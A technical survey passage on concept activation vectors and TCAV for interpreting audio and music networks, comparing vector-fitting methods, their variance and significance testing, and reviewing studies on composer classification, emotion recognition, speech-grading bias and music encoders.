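The average cosine similarity between the FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. When only the random pictures changed, two SVM vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for two FastCAV vectors. In these experiments, changing the random pictures therefore altered an SVM's vector far more than switching from the SVM to FastCAV did. FastCAV was more consistent partly because it uses the average of the concept pictures, which stayed the same. Any error in that average affected all 30 vectors equally, so it didn't lower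 their similarity.

The researchers recommend at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for some concepts. All their experiments used images, but the speed should carry over to audio because it depends on the arithmetic, not on what the activations represent. It is less certain that the two methods would agree as closely on audio.

The mean difference matches the solution of Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, when the activations in each set follow a Gaussian distribution, the two sets are the same size, and the activations within each set vary equally in all directions, with no correlation between channels. Schmalwasser and colleagues connect this to the SVM through an earlier result that an SVM's solution equals Fisher's discriminant computed on the clips that determine the SVM's boundary. In a very high-dimensional space, these tend to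 be most of the clips. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong.

### Where the methods diverge

A background hum is enough to break the last condition. Suppose channel 1 responds to both vibrato and hum, and channel 2 responds only to hum. A clip's activation is then

$$a = (c + n,\; n)$$

where $c$ is 1 with vibrato and 0 without it, and $n$ is the amount of hum. The hum varies from clip to clip but is equally strong on average in both sets.

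Channel 1 alone can't identify vibrato. A clip with vibrato and a hum of 4 is at (5, 4), and a clip with no vibrato and a hum of 9 is at (9, 9), so channel 1 is higher for the clip without vibrato. Subtracting channel 2 cancels the hum and leaves exactly $c$, so the best separator is (1, −1), which classifies every clip correctly. But adding vibrato to the clip at (9, 9) moves it to (10, 9), so the concept lies along (1, 0). The classifier gives channel 2 a negative weight only to remove the hum, not because vibrato lowers it.

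The difference can change a conclusion about the network. Suppose a class's logit equals $a_2$. Adding vibrato to a clip doesn't change this logit, so the correct concept sensitivity is zero. But a step along the SVM's vector, (1, −1), lowers the logit, so an analyst using that vector would conclude that vibrato counts against the class.

Real channels also contain noise of their own. If the hum has variance $s^2$ and each channel has independent noise with variance $\delta^2$, Fisher's discriminant multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly the channels vary together:

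$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_C - \mu_N) \propto \left(1,\; -\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \delta^2}\right)$$

With no independent noise, this gives (1, −1). It gives (1, −0.5) when the noise has the same variance as the hum, and approaches (1, 0) when the noise is much larger. Penalising large weights has the same effect as adding noise to each channel, so strong regularisation moves the classifier back towards the mean difference.

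Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, draw on brain imaging research for two terms that capture this distinction. A filter is a classifier's weight vector, and it measures how useful each channel is for telling the two sets apart. A pattern measures how far the concept moves each channel. They propose using the pattern as the CAV:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}$$

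Here $t$ is the concept label of a clip, and the formula applies to each channel separately. With labels of 0 and 1, the result equals the difference of the two averages. It is (1, 0) in the hum example and (3, 1) for the six clips.

Pattern-based CAVs and FastCAV point in the same direction when each clip either has the concept or lacks it. Schnoor and colleagues show that FastCAV equals the pattern-based CAV multiplied by the fraction of clips that lack the concept, which is one half for sets of equal size. The two are therefore identical once scaled to length 1. The covariance formula for pattern-based CAVs could also accept graded labels, such as vibrato depth, but FastCAV has no equivalent. Pahde and colleagues assume yes-or-no labels and leave other kinds to future work.

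The mean difference can still be wrong if the examples are badly chosen, since the result (1, 0) depends on both sets having the same average hum. If the vibrato clips come from a noisier room and have two more units of hum on average, the mean difference becomes (3, 2), which points partly in the direction of the hum. The best separator is still (1, −1), because subtracting the channels still cancels the hum. Pahde and colleagues prove that the pattern is robust to noise in the activations only when the noise is independent of the concept label, a condition that a confound like this hum violates.

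### How closely the vectors match the true direction

To find the true direction of a concept in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept and took the difference between their activations. The three datasets were: photographs of skin lesions, some with an added timestamp; X-rays of children's hands, some with increased brightness; and synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the SVM's normal was at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets. As expected, the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

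The scale of the activations also affects the fitted vector. If one channel's values become 1,000 times larger, the pattern's entry for that channel grows by the same factor, because the concept now moves the channel 1,000 times as far. In an unpenalised logistic regression, the channel's weight becomes 1,000 times smaller, since that is enough to produce the same score. Rescaling the channels before fitting brought the classifiers' vectors closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer.

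Pahde and colleagues also deliberately mislabeled some concept examples. As the share of wrong labels increased, the classifiers' directions quickly got worse, while the pattern's quality stayed high. This robustness would be useful for audio datasets with unreliable tags, but the test covered only one layer of VGG16 and one artificial concept, the timestamp.

To test whether the better direction matters in practice, the researchers used ten classes of synthetic birds, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so a network could recognise the class only by that part, and the part's TCAV score should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the patterns gave the most extreme scores possible, while the classifiers' vectors gave less extreme ones. On ResNet18, every method gave the most extreme scores. Most of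 the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new pictures, so high held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee that the normal is a good concept direction.

In another experiment, they trained networks to use the timestamp as a shortcut for detecting melanoma, then tried to remove the shortcut by penalising dependence on the timestamp's CAV during further training. When every test picture had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before the correction. It rose to between 30% and 37% with vectors from four types of classifier, and to 69% with the pattern. On pictures without timestamps, its accuracy fell only from 82% to 80%. The pattern had a much smaller advantage in a vision transformer, raising accuracy from 67% to 73%, compared with 72% for logistic regression.

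These results are harder to reconcile with those of Schmalwasser and colleagues than they first appear. Their cosine similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, which is enough to matter when a class depends on a distractor such as the hum. They also fitted their vectors to 120 pictures in spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. So few examples give a classifier little information about which channels vary together, which may be why its vector stayed fairly close to the mean difference. Thousands of clips and a pooled embedding of 512 numbers would give it much more of this information, and the two methods could diverge further.

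Pahde and colleagues recommend using a classifier's weights to detect a concept and the pattern to measure or change how the concept affects a network. None of these studies measured alignment on audio, but the matched vibrato recordings described earlier would make it possible. The average difference in activation between each phrase played with vibrato and the same phrase played without it estimates the true direction. An analyst could compare a vibrato CAV fitted to ordinary recordings with that estimate.

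### How much the vector varies

A CAV depends on which clips happen to be in the two sets. Schnoor and colleagues treat it as a random vector and derive its average and its spread. For the mean difference, with $n_C$ concept clips and $n_N$ negatives, the results are

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_N, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

where $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_N$ describe how much activations vary within each set. In the six-clip example, each channel has an estimated variance of 1 in both sets, so the variances of the CAV's two entries add up to 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. Using 300 negatives instead of three reduces the second term to less than 0.01 but leaves the first at 0.67. Negatives are usually cheap and concept clips expensive, so the concept clips soon set the limit on precision.

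In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that, with the concept examples fixed, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$ for a large number of negatives, $N$. This holds for logistic regression, SVMs and mean differences. The proof for logistic regression requires some negatives to lie beyond the average concept example in every direction. Wenkmann and Garreau consider this condition mild, but it could fail if, for example, all concept clips are solo violin and the negatives contain nothing similar.

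They tested the theory on images, tables of personal data, text, and models that combine images with text, but not on audio. For each setting they fitted 50 vectors with between 10 and 300 negatives each, and repeated the experiment ten times. They report that variance fell roughly as 1/N in every setting, but their fitted curves differ greatly between methods. In one layer of ResNet50, going from 10 to 300 negatives reduced the variance by about 95% for the mean difference, 86% for logistic regression and only 37% for the SVM. The SVM's variance levelled off at a high value, which the theory doesn't predict, so with an SVM it is safer to check how much the vectors vary than to rely on the formula.

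The choice of negatives seems to be the main cause of the variation on the tabular data. Fitting software often starts from random weights, which could also contribute, but Wenkmann and Garreau found almost no effect when they changed the starting point of a logistic regression on that data. The layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the penalty all affected the size of the variance. Using more concept examples also made the vectors steadier.

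The mean difference produced the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend it for applications that depend on the vector itself, with as many negative examples per fit as computing time allows. A TCAV score can remain unstable even when the vector is stable, so they recommend averaging scores over several fits with fewer negative examples each.

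### How the negatives shape the vector

More clips make a CAV more consistent, but it still depends on the kind of negatives used. By the formula above, the vector approaches $\mu_C - \mu_N$ as both sets grow, and $\mu_N$ varies with the source of the negatives. Suppose the analyst in the two-dimensional example replaces her negatives with clips from another catalogue, at (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 5). Their average is (3, 4), so the mean difference becomes (1, −2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.14 with the original vector (3, 1). If a class has a logit equal to $a_2$, the concept now appears to lower that logit, whereas before it appeared to raise it. The vibrato clips and the network haven't changed, and adding another thousand clips from the new catalogue would give roughly the same new direction.

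Schnoor and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this dependence to manipulate an explanation. They demonstrated the worst case on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They chose a positive or negative sign for each of three classes, then used optimisation to find a vector that pushed each class's scores away from its chosen sign. Two choices of signs produced clearly different distributions of concept sensitivity for the same layer. The attack works on hidden activations, so it doesn't show that an attacker could get the same result by choosing real pictures, let alone recordings, as negatives. It does mean that readers can't fully assess a CAV result without knowing what the negatives were.

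Of these studies, Schnoor and colleagues' test of the accuracy theory came closest to using sound. They trained a small network to classify synthetic sine waves that differed in amplitude, frequency and trend. From the averages and spreads of the activations, they accurately predicted the error rate of a "high frequency" classifier. But the negative examples were random noise, so the classifier may have learned to tell waves from noise rather than high frequencies from low ones. Low-frequency waves would have been better negatives for a CAV meant to represent frequency.

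An analyst can also choose negatives to distinguish related concepts. Kim and colleagues observe that such concepts, like brown and black hair, often have overlapping CAVs, and propose relative CAVs, which use examples of the related concepts as negatives instead of random examples. A relative CAV for "striped" might use dotted and meshed pictures as negatives. In audio, an analyst could contrast trumpet clips with trombone and French horn clips. The resulting vector would largely omit what brass instruments have in common, whereas a vector fitted against random music would include it. The two vectors could therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a genre classifier relies on trumpets.

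## Testing whether a concept influences a class

The classifier behind a CAV can show that a network encodes vibrato at some layer. An analyst tests whether the network's score for a class depends on vibrato at that layer by combining the CAV with the gradient of that class's logit.

### From a gradient to a score

Concept sensitivity is the rate at which a class's logit changes when a clip's activation moves a small step along the CAV:

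$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \varepsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

As before, $f_l(x)$ is the activation of layer $l$ for clip $x$, $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network up to the logit of class $k$, and $v$ is the CAV. Software uses the second form. It runs the clip through the network, backpropagates from the logit to get the gradient at layer $l$, and takes the dot product of that gradient with the CAV.

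Kim and colleagues define the TCAV score of a class as the share of its clips with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of clips in class } k \text{ with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of clips in class } k}$$

Take the vibrato vector (3, 1) from the six-clip example and suppose that a genre network has five classical recordings to explain. The gradient of the classical logit differs from clip to clip:

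| Clip | Gradient | Product with (3, 1) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | Yes |
| B | (−1, 2) | −1 | No |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| D | (−1, 0) | −3 | No |
| E | (2, −1) | 5 | Yes |

Three of the five products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. Scaling the CAV to length 1 would divide every product by about 3.16 and leave the score unchanged.

The score ignores the size of the sensitivities. If clip E's sensitivity were 500 instead of 5, the score would still be 0.6. A class with five sensitivities of 0.001 would score 1, even though vibrato barely affects it. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes size. An average would do so, but it can depend on a single clip. The five sensitivities here average 1 only because of clip E, since the other four add up to zero.

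A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive, so a score of 0 can mean that vibrato lowers the logit for every clip or that it has no effect on any of them. Recomputing the score with the CAV reversed distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

Sensitivity is also a local derivative, so a larger step can have the opposite effect. Suppose the logit is $6a_1 - a_1^2$, which peaks at $a_1 = 3$. At $a_1 = 2$ the slope is 2, so a small step towards vibrato raises the logit. But adding the full vector (3, 1) increases $a_1$ to 5, and the logit falls from 8 to 5.

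Adding vibrato to a recording changes the spectrogram. The resulting change in the activation may differ between a violin and a voice, and it need not follow the CAV exactly, so a step along the CAV, however large, isn't the same as adding vibrato. With a vector like the SVM's in the hum example, even the sign of the measured effect can be misleading.

Finally, the derivative measures the change in one class's logit, but the predicted probability depends on the logits of all classes. Suppose jazz and blues are the only classes and start with equal logits. If a step in the concept's direction raises the jazz logit by 1 and the blues logit by 2, jazz has a positive sensitivity to the concept, but its probability drops from 50% to 27%.

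### The significance test

Even a CAV fitted to random clips produces a TCAV score, and this score isn't reliably close to 0.5. If a class's clips all have similar gradients, about half of random directions score close to 1 and the other half close to 0. These scores average 0.5 because a direction and its opposite are equally likely.

Kim and colleagues compute a score for each of their repeated fits and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. The test divides this difference by its standard error. Suppose ten fits give a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√10, or about 0.032, so the mean is about 3.2 standard errors above 0.5 and the p-value is about 0.01.

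*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of the test that compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors. Unlike a comparison with a fixed value of 0.5, this accounts for how widely random scores vary.

Testing three concepts on 13 classes takes 39 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about two will pass by chance even if no concept influences any class. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0013 here, so a p-value of 0.01 would no longer count as significant. Kim and colleagues divide their threshold by two.

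The test is easy to pass when there are many fits. With 500 fits and the same standard deviation of 0.1, a mean score of 0.51 is significant at the 0.05 level, so it makes sense to report the mean and spread of the scores along with the test result.

The test also can't detect a confound in the concept set, because every fit reuses the same concept clips. If those clips are all violin recordings, the 500 vectors will all point towards violins, and their scores will agree closely.

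### When only a linear map follows the layer

Suppose the network computes the classical logit from the layer's activation as $2a_1 - a_2 + 4$. The gradient is then (2, −1) for every clip, so any given CAV yields the same sensitivity for all clips, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. For example, the CAV (3, 1) gives a sensitivity of 5 and a score of 1, while (1, 3) gives a sensitivity of −1 and a score of 0.

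Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove this for any layer from which the network computes the logit as a weighted sum plus a constant, $w_k \cdot a + b_k$:

$$S_k(x) = w_k \cdot v \quad \text{for every } x, \qquad \text{TCAV}_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_k \cdot v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The result applies to the last hidden layer of most classifiers, including the 32-neuron layer in Das and Hitzler's genre network. In networks that average over time and frequency just before the output layer, it also applies to the layer before the averaging, because averaging is linear. It doesn't apply if there is a ReLU between the layer and the output, or if the analyst takes the gradient of the probability instead of the logit.

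At such a layer, the score doesn't depend on the class's clips. An analyst could replace the classical recordings with heavy metal and get the same score for the classical logit. A mean score of 0.8 over 500 fits means that 400 of the vectors had a positive dot product with the class's weights. At an earlier layer, 0.8 could instead mean that vibrato raises the logit for 80% of the clips, so readers need to know the layer to interpret a mean score.

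### The last layer as a stand-in for earlier ones

Aslam and colleagues use this result to avoid computing a gradient for every clip. At the penultimate layer, they instead multiply the CAV by the class's weights once. They propose using this layer's score in place of separate scores for the last few layers before it. They also replace the SVM with the pattern-based CAV, which here is the mean difference.

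To test the shortcut, they measured the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. Two unrelated lists of zeros and ones would have an agreement of about 0.5. They tested 28 concepts in total, using three image networks, four image datasets and a text classifier for toxic comments, but no audio networks.

In ResNet50 and InceptionV3, the layer nearest to the penultimate one had an agreement of at least 0.95 on every image dataset. This is almost entirely because only averaging separates the two layers, and averaging the activations before or after taking the mean difference gives the same result.

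Agreement was above 0.75 in 45 of the 60 results, which cover five layers in each image network across the datasets, but it was sometimes much lower. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, agreement in ResNet50 fell to 0.66 one layer further back and 0.24 three layers before that, so the early scores mostly contradicted the late ones. SVM vectors agreed better on ImageNet, with 0.93 and 0.44 at the same two layers, and the researchers recommend SVMs for such complex tasks. An analyst can't know in advance how well the scores from different layers of an audio network will agree.

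The mean difference gave steadier scores than the SVM, with a lower average standard deviation across fits in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. In one test, the networks classified hair as blond or not, and the concept was wearing a necktie. Over 99% of the blond people in the dataset wore no necktie, so a necktie should count towards "not blond". At one late layer of DenseNet121, the SVM vectors gave a score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.40, which wasn't significant, while the mean difference gave 1.00 with no variation.

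The shortcut reduced computing time by 13% to 32%, depending on the layer. That seems a small gain for losing the differences in sensitivity between clips of the same class. At an earlier layer, an analyst could discover that vibrato raises the classical logit for string quartets but not for operas. This isn't possible at the penultimate layer, because all classical clips have the same sensitivity there.

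### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

A TCAV score can stay unstable even when the CAV is stable, because each clip counts as 1 if its estimated sensitivity is positive and 0 if it is negative. Suppose a clip's true sensitivity is zero. Its estimated sensitivity might be 0.1 with one set of negative examples and −0.1 with another, which would change its count from 1 to 0. With a hundred times as many examples, the estimates might be 0.01 and −0.01, but the count would still change.

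Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace this vote with a smooth one. For a class with $m$ clips, their score is

$$\text{TCAV}^{(\kappa)}_k = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\, \frac{S_k(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right), \qquad \tau_i^2 = g_i^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(v)\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for clip $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation the clip's sensitivity would have if the analyst repeatedly redrew the examples and refitted the CAV. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The number $\kappa$ sets how steeply it rises, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score.

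In the six-clip example, the CAV's two entries are uncorrelated, and each has an estimated variance of 2/3. With $\kappa = 1$, the votes of clips A to E are about 1.00, 0.29, 0.89, 0.00 and 1.00, so the score is 0.64. Clips B and C no longer count as definite because their sensitivities are small compared with their uncertainty.

With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the clip's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior knowledge of the sensitivity. This setting doesn't guarantee a score near 0.5 for a neutral concept, because a clip whose true sensitivity is zero is equally likely to get any vote between 0 and 1.

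A common way to stabilise TCAV is to split the examples into $s$ batches, fit a CAV to each and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues also recommend setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, which gives the same expected score with a single CAV fitted to all the examples. With five batches and one clip whose true sensitivity is zero, their formulas give a variance of 0.25 for the ordinary score, 0.05 for the average over batches and 0.032 for the smooth version.

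Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over several fits, but Schnoor and colleagues advise using all the examples for one CAV. They prove that, under their model, the smooth score for a whole class never varies more than the average over batches. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the covariance of the CAV. In practice she has to estimate it, but only its effect along each gradient, so a few dozen clips per set should give a usable value.

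The method was tested on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and an image network whose nonlinear final part allowed intermediate scores. Each CAV used between 40 and 400 examples, which were redrawn 250 times for each setting. The smooth score that imitates batches varied least, and the ordinary TCAV score varied most. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed. The method is therefore unlikely to change which concept ranks highest, but it gives a better idea of how far to trust a borderline score.

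Smoothing can't correct a badly chosen direction. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV fitted to all birds partly represents the species. When the researchers compared scores against a direction that gave each species equal weight, the setting $\kappa = 1$ lost its advantage. The same would happen with a vibrato CAV that partly represents violins.

### Three musical concepts and 13 composers

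Foscarin and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind on music in 2022. Their composer classifier, a version of ResNet-50, was 93% accurate. Besides the Alberti bass and contrapuntal texture, they tested "difficult-to-play music", using 30 excerpts from pieces that the publisher G. Henle ranks as difficult. They took these from several composers so that the CAV wouldn't just represent a single composer.

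For each concept they fitted ten SVMs, each with a different random set as negatives. All the SVMs were more than 90% accurate, and most made no errors. The researchers then computed TCAV scores on pieces that the network hadn't trained on, cut into 20-second segments, and divided the significance threshold of 0.05 by 13, the number of composers. These results were significant:

| Concept | Raises the logit of | Lowers the logit of |
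|---|---|---|
| Alberti bass | Bach, Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven, Brahms | Chopin, Liszt, Debussy, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff |
| Difficult-to-play music | Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Bach, Haydn, Mozart |
| Contrapuntal texture | Bach, Mozart | Schubert, Chopin, Liszt, Debussy |

The other 16 of the 39 results were not significant, including all three for Scarlatti. The researchers think the Scarlatti results fit his very unusual style. They find it remarkable that the network may have learned the abstract concept of difficulty, for which Liszt, Scriabin and Rachmaninoff are obvious candidates.

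A single direction from older to newer music could explain much of the table more simply, if the Alberti-bass vector points one way along it and the difficulty vector points the other. Six composers have significant results for both concepts, and the two results have opposite signs for all six. The cosine similarity between the two vectors would help to test this explanation. A relative CAV that contrasts difficult and easy pieces by the same composers would test it more directly.

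The 0-or-1 result very probably applies to these scores, which come from the penultimate layer. The researchers also used that layer for a second method that needs separate positions in pitch and time, so it comes before the network averages over positions. A standard ResNet-50 ends with that averaging and one linear layer. Unless they changed this ending, only linear steps follow the penultimate layer, and each fit gave each composer a score of exactly 0 or 1. Their table gives only the signs of the average scores, so readers can't see this.

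The plus sign for Mozart and the Alberti bass would then mean that nearly all ten vectors had a positive product with Mozart's weights, not that most Mozart segments responded to the concept.

A t-test is also poorly suited to ten scores that are each zero or one. If the researchers tested against 0.5, as Kim and colleagues do, nine matching scores out of ten would give a p-value of about 0.003, just below their threshold of 0.0038. The exact probability of at least nine matching results in ten fair coin tosses is 0.02, so under an exact test only concepts with ten matching scores would pass.

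### Finding musical concepts without examples

Foscarin and colleagues' second method looks for concepts that nobody has defined in advance. At each position in pitch and time, the convolutional layer outputs a vector with one number per channel. Non-negative Tucker decomposition approximates all these vectors as weighted sums of a few shared ones, using no negative numbers. Each shared vector is a channel-CAV, and the researchers compute its concept sensitivity in the usual way. The weights also give each channel-CAV's location in the piano roll, and the researchers display this location as a heatmap.

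A user sees and hears the five excerpts in which a vector is most active and the five in which it is least active, then tries to name what the first five have in common. To check how much information the decomposition loses, the researchers put the approximated activations back into the network and counted how many predictions stayed the same. With two composers, three to five vectors were enough to reach the maximum count.

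One vector raised Chopin's logit and lowered Bach's. Its top excerpts contained fast runs in thirds, sixths or octaves, mostly in the upper register. The researchers consider such runs typical of Chopin and absent from Bach. Other vectors were hard to name. Some seemed to combine two musical ideas, and sometimes two vectors corresponded to the same idea. The method doesn't require anyone to build concept sets, but the names depend on how a listener interprets five excerpts, and the researchers didn't test whether different musicologists would choose the same names.

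### Voice pitch and emotion

In *Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), Asokan, Kumar and colleagues studied a network that recognises six emotions from video, sound and transcripts. Of their three concepts, only voice pitch concerns sound. The other two are facial expression and whether the words are positive or negative.

The network was trained on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations between ten speakers. It was 47.4% accurate with sound alone and 57.5% with all three inputs. Its audio input is a list of measurements such as pitch and intensity, not a spectrogram. The researchers used 620 utterances with an estimated pitch above 250 Hz as the concept set and 1,706 lower-pitched ones as negatives. They fitted 30 CAVs at a layer that processes only sound and another 30 at a layer that combines the three inputs.

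At the sound-only layer, voice pitch had its highest TCAV scores for anger (0.865) and frustration (0.726). This matches the common association of these emotions with a raised voice, but excitement did not score high, though it should have for the same reason. At the combined layer, the scores were 1 for sadness, 0.988 for neutral speech, 0.875 for frustration and 0.843 for happiness. The researchers say these scores contradict their expectation and suggest that some calmer utterances in the dataset are high-pitched.

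A concept can score highly and still fail the significance test. Asokan and colleagues also fitted 50 vectors to randomly labelled utterances, and required a concept's scores to differ significantly from those of at least 40 of them. Voice pitch had a near-perfect score of 0.988 for neutral speech at the combined layer, but failed the test because its scores did not differ significantly from those of at least 11 random vectors.

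The CAV also probably does not represent pitch alone. Women's speaking voices average roughly 200 Hz and men's roughly 120 Hz, so most utterances above 250 Hz probably come from women. The researchers also chose the high-pitched examples from videos with many happy, excited or frustrated utterances, and the low-pitched ones from videos with many neutral utterances. The CAV may therefore partly represent the speaker's sex and the emotions that the network was trained to separate. Comparing high-pitched and low-pitched utterances by the same speaker with the same emotion would remove both problems.

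### First language and the grading of spoken English

*Beyond Genre* mentions earlier work that used CAVs to study accent bias in speech. This is most likely a 2021 study by Wei and colleagues on the automatic grading of spoken English, rather than speech recognition. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) summarises that study and extends it to newer models. Wei and colleagues deliberately gave a grader that used hand-designed speech features a bias related to speakers' first language, and their CAVs detected the bias. Concepts flagged using the training data also corresponded to bias on test responses marked by experts.

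For speech recognition, *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) estimates accent directions from mean shifts in activations. It tests these directions by adding them to a layer and observing the effect, rather than by computing TCAV scores.

A grader outputs one number instead of a logit for each class, so the analyst takes the gradient of the predicted grade. Following Wei and colleagues, Labroo and colleagues also replace the count of positive signs with the average cosine distance between the CAV and the gradient:

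$$B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \cos(v, g_i)\bigr)$$

When $B$ is 1, moving along the CAV doesn't change the grade, to a first approximation. A value below 1 means the concept tends to raise the grade, and a value above 1 means it tends to lower it. For the five classical clips, $B$ is 0.82. Unlike the TCAV score, $B$ depends on how closely each gradient lines up with the CAV. It still ignores the length of the gradient, so it doesn't show how many points a concept adds to a grade.

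The researchers studied two graders. One uses BERT, a language model, and receives only a transcript of the speech. The other uses Whisper and receives both the sound and the transcript. Their main data came from a business English test that humans graded from 0 to 6, with 1,657 speakers in the training set. The concepts were gender, age of 30 or under, and six first languages. They also tested proficiency levels as a check, since a working grader should depend on them.

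They examined two layers in each grader, the second of which feeds directly into a linear output. The gradient at that second layer is the same for every speaker, so a TCAV score would be 0 or 1. The cosine can still take intermediate values, but its size is hard to compare between layers. A random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.22 with the gradient in the BERT grader's 20-dimensional layer, compared with about ±0.02 in the Whisper grader's 2,048-dimensional layer. A $B$ of 0.9 would be unremarkable in the BERT grader's layer but striking in the Whisper grader's.

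First language is also related to ability in these data. The 135 Dutch speakers averaged a grade of 4.46, compared with 3.64 for everyone else, and the 207 Gujarati speakers averaged 3.31, compared with 3.76 for everyone else. A "Dutch" CAV may therefore partly point towards good English, which a fair grader should respond to. Gender is a cleaner test because women and men both averaged 3.69. To test language, an analyst could match speakers by grade before fitting the CAV, just as *Beyond Genre* balances singers by genre.

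Labroo and colleagues found that how well a classifier could recover a concept depended strongly on the grader and the layer, not just on the concept. The concept's effect on the grade also differed between the two graders. A concept that was easy to recover did not necessarily influence the grade, so the researchers treat a result as a sign of possible bias only if a classifier can recover the concept and the CAV aligns with the gradient.

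They also fitted CAVs to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and converted the vectors back to the original space. This made the concepts easier to recover but weakened their measured effect on the grade, especially in the smaller layers. The autoencoder may have removed something in the original vectors that was related to the grade but wasn't part of the concept. But it may also have failed to reproduce the part of the activation through which the concept affects the grade, in which case the weaker effect would underestimate the bias.

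## Projecting sounds onto a concept vector and shifting activations along it

TCAV differentiates a class score, which encoders such as MERT don't produce. An analyst who has only embeddings can still check which side of a CAV's boundary each clip falls on. If she can also access the hidden layers, she can move an activation along the CAV, run the rest of the network and see what changes.

### Alignment without a class score

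In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur use the classifier behind the CAV directly. Its score for an embedding $x$ is the projection

$$p(x) = v \cdot x + b$$

with $v$ and $b$ taken from a logistic regression. The projection score of a genre is the share of its clips with a positive projection. The constant cancels out of a derivative, so TCAV can ignore it, but here it sets the position of the boundary and so affects which clips count.

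A projection score describes where a genre's clips lie, but it doesn't measure how an output responds to the concept. In the six-clip vibrato example, the projection was $3a_1 + a_2 - 9$. Three opera recordings at (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 0) have projections of 2, 4 and 6, so opera's projection score is 1. But if a network computes its opera logit as $10 - a_1$, a step towards vibrato lowers that logit for every recording, so the TCAV score is 0.

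Gebhardt and colleagues also call their measure a TCAV score. In the public conference reviews of *Beyond Genre*, one referee asked for a new name because the measure differs so much from the original. The referee also suggested training a genre classifier on the embeddings to supply the missing gradients. This approach would test the new classifier as well as the encoder, and if the classifier were linear, every score would be 0 or 1.

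### Singers' gender and language in four encoders

Gebhardt and colleagues wanted to know whether music encoders link genres to traits of the singer that don't define the genre. They used STraDa, a dataset that lists the lead singer's gender and language for over 25,000 tracks, and got 30-second previews of 22,168 of them from Deezer. They added 251 tracks from playlists to fill rare combinations of genre and gender, and labelled these by ear.

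They defined nine concepts: male vocals, female vocals and seven languages. Within each genre, they drew equal numbers of tracks with and without the concept, with at most 50 of each for training, so a female-vocals classifier couldn't succeed just by learning that metal singers are mostly men. For each concept and encoder, they fitted 500 CAVs, each on a random, balanced quarter of the data.

The four encoders were MERT, Whisper, MuQ and MuQ-MuLan. Like MERT, MuQ learned from music without human labels. MuQ-MuLan extends MuQ by training it with a text encoder on music and descriptions. The female-vocals classifiers were more than 80% accurate on average for every encoder except MuQ-MuLan. The Portuguese classifiers were almost perfectly accurate with Whisper, but with the other three encoders they were less accurate than the female-vocals classifiers.

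| Encoder | Projection scores for female vocals | Projection scores for Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| MERT | Above 0.5 for electronic, R&B and soul; below for metal, rock, hip-hop and classical | Above 0.5 for hip-hop (the strongest), Latin American and Brazilian music; below for rock, Christian music and blues |
| Whisper | Below 0.5 for metal and hip-hop; above for classical | Close to 0.5 for most genres; slightly above for Brazilian music |
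| MuQ | Mostly small deviations, similar to Whisper's; above 0.5 for classical | Above 0.5 for Latin American and Brazilian music; neutral or below elsewhere |
| MuQ-MuLan | Mostly the same directions as MuQ, but much stronger | The same pattern as MuQ, but stronger |

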